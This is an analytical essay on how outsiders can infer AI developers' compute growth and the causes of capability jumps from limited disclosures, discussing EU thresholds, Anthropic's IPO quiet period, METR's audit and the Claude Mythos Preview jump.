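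Even the date on which a model crosses a threshold can show how fast its developer's compute is growing. The invented developer reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in year 5 if growth continued at 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, and in year 7 if it fell to 0.2. A public list with dates would distinguish these cases without revealing exact compute. The EU's threshold no longer does this for the leading developers, which passed it long ago. Higher thresholds at each order of magnitude would still work, because a developer growing at 0.6 would cross one every 20 months and one growing at 0.2 would take five years.

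AI developers do not always publish the training-data summaries that the law requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect. The European Commission could not enforce the duty until later that year. Of the five summaries the researchers reviewed, mostly from open-source developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, did not pass. The researchers presume that the large companies were exploiting the enforcement delay, but they have no direct evidence of the motive.

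This pattern of compliance leaves forecasters with the original problem, because the developers that obeyed the rule were not the ones whose frontier figures are missing. Even full compliance would not reveal compute, because an analyst who knew the amount of data would still need the model's size.

Securities law has produced more disclosure. IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* explains that a company must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. Anthropic's statement of 26 October gave outsiders audited accounts, including its compute and infrastructure costs. The company had to disclose that total whether it was high or low, although the law does not require a breakdown by model.

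Independent auditors can see figures that no law requires companies to publish. METR saw Anthropic's training compute and could report, without revealing the figures, that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Such a statement can rule out an explanation even when outsiders cannot check the calculation. However, Anthropic invited METR and controlled what METR could publish. KSL reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from that of the evaluators Anthropic has promised to host as part of its commitment to slow the frontier. If those evaluators reported the same figures on fixed dates, Anthropic would have less control over when outsiders learned of a change in growth.

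### Anthropic's quiet period as an outside cause

If an outside rule stopped developers from publishing their figures, whatever those figures were, whether a figure was missing would not depend on its value. The rule could also serve as the variable that Heckman's method requires, one that affects disclosure but not growth.

Anthropic's listing is a possible example. Anthropic completed its share sale on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). The quiet period, during which a newly listed company avoids statements that might influence investors, ends 25 days later, on 14 December. Anthropic did not choose the length of this period, and the end date is unrelated to how well its models perform.

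But Anthropic chose when to list. CBS News' *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO* quotes a company statement saying that its first, confidential filing gave it "the option to go public" and that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors." Growth could easily be one of those factors, since Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. A fast-growing company can sell its shares on better terms, so an analyst who compared silent, newly listed developers with the rest would partly be comparing fast growers with slow ones. The listing therefore fails Heckman's requirement, even though the quiet-period rule is external.

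Comparing what Anthropic publishes just before and just after 14 December is more promising, because the quality of its models should not change on that day. If Anthropic then publishes a log-perplexity series like OpenAI's, the rule becomes a plausible explanation for its earlier silence, but if it publishes nothing for months, the rule was probably not the main reason. OpenAI released its series three days after Anthropic listed, so Anthropic has not yet had a chance to respond outside the quiet period.

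Other evidence suggests that the legal restrictions did not ban all technical disclosures. METR published its report, which included index results for unreleased models, on 5 November, between Anthropic's public filing and its listing. The quiet period is also too short for much improvement to go unseen. At 29 index points a year, the rate since October 2025, Anthropic's models would improve by about two points in 25 days.

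thezvi mentions a second legal risk, which would have a different effect on the data. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over important facts that a company left out of its registration statement. If Anthropic now published a log-perplexity figure that it already had in October, they could ask why the filing omitted it. This is a commentator's reading of the law, and Anthropic has not given it as a reason. If it is right, the danger is greatest for a figure that would have surprised investors, so a value on the old trend would be safer to publish than one far from it. Silence for that reason would be informative, and the risk would not end on 14 December.

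### Was the Mythos jump due to scale or better methods?

The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows that an analyst can face the same problem when a model's capability score is public but its compute is not. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that the model represented about six months of progress in two. A simple way to describe such a score is

S = α + β·log₁₀(C·E),

where C is training compute and E is the efficiency of the training methods. The product C·E is effective compute. A jump in the score reveals at most the increase in this product, so a larger run and a better method look the same.

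Suppose the earlier pace of progress came from fivefold yearly growth in compute and a yearly doubling of efficiency. Effective compute then grew tenfold a year, so six months of progress required it to grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Each combination below would produce the observed jump.

| Change in training compute | Change in efficiency needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times better |
| 2 times more | 1.6 times better |
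| 3.2 times more | None |
| 5 times more | 37% worse |

Todd noted that Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, compute also rose about fivefold, which would more than account for the jump. But price also depends on demand, profit margins and chip supply, so it is a weak guide to model size.

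Todd considered four explanations. The score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. The company might have made an unusually large increase in compute that it could not repeat. AI systems might have been learning general skills for long tasks, which would make further gains easier. Or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two most plausible. He calculated that even if researchers had become 1.6 times as productive, an estimate he took from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, progress would speed up only about 1.2 times, because research also depends on compute.

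Forecasters could test these explanations without knowing the compute, because they imply different rates of progress for later models. After a fluke or an unrepeatable run, progress should return to the old pace or slower, whereas better skills or AI assistance should keep it fast. The internal models in METR's report stayed above the old trend, which is strong evidence against a single jump followed by a return to normal. METR also ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the overall acceleration.

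Neither finding shows how much compute went into Mythos. Compute could have risen sharply for that model and then levelled off, without growing faster over the whole period. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal refit of METR's chart on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, this gives about 25 points a year after Mythos, compared with about 29 in METR's main fit. The two fits give Mythos very different roles, but their growth over the following year differs by only about four points.

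After METR's report, nostalgebraist offered another explanation on the same forum, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic's speedup might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later. It is visible in Epoch's public index even without Anthropic's internal models, and the industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

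On this account, Anthropic would settle at its new pace, whereas growing help from AI would make progress accelerate further. METR may have been able to examine this idea directly, because its list of evidence, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes separate data on pre-training and reinforcement learning and on the compute for each domain. METR's published view is that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, which leaves room for a late gain from reasoning.

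Log-perplexity for Anthropic's models would be a better public test, because reasoning raises benchmark scores without lowering log-perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A late gain from reasoning could not produce that change. If Anthropic's series showed a similar break in late 2025, better pre-training must have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration too. If the series showed no break, nostalgebraist's explanation would become more likely.

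Such a series would still not separate the effect of compute from that of methods within pre-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* mainly credits long-term research and compute, without separating the two. To separate them for either company, outsiders would need the training compute of at least two models on either side of the break, or an auditor's statement of how much that compute had grown.
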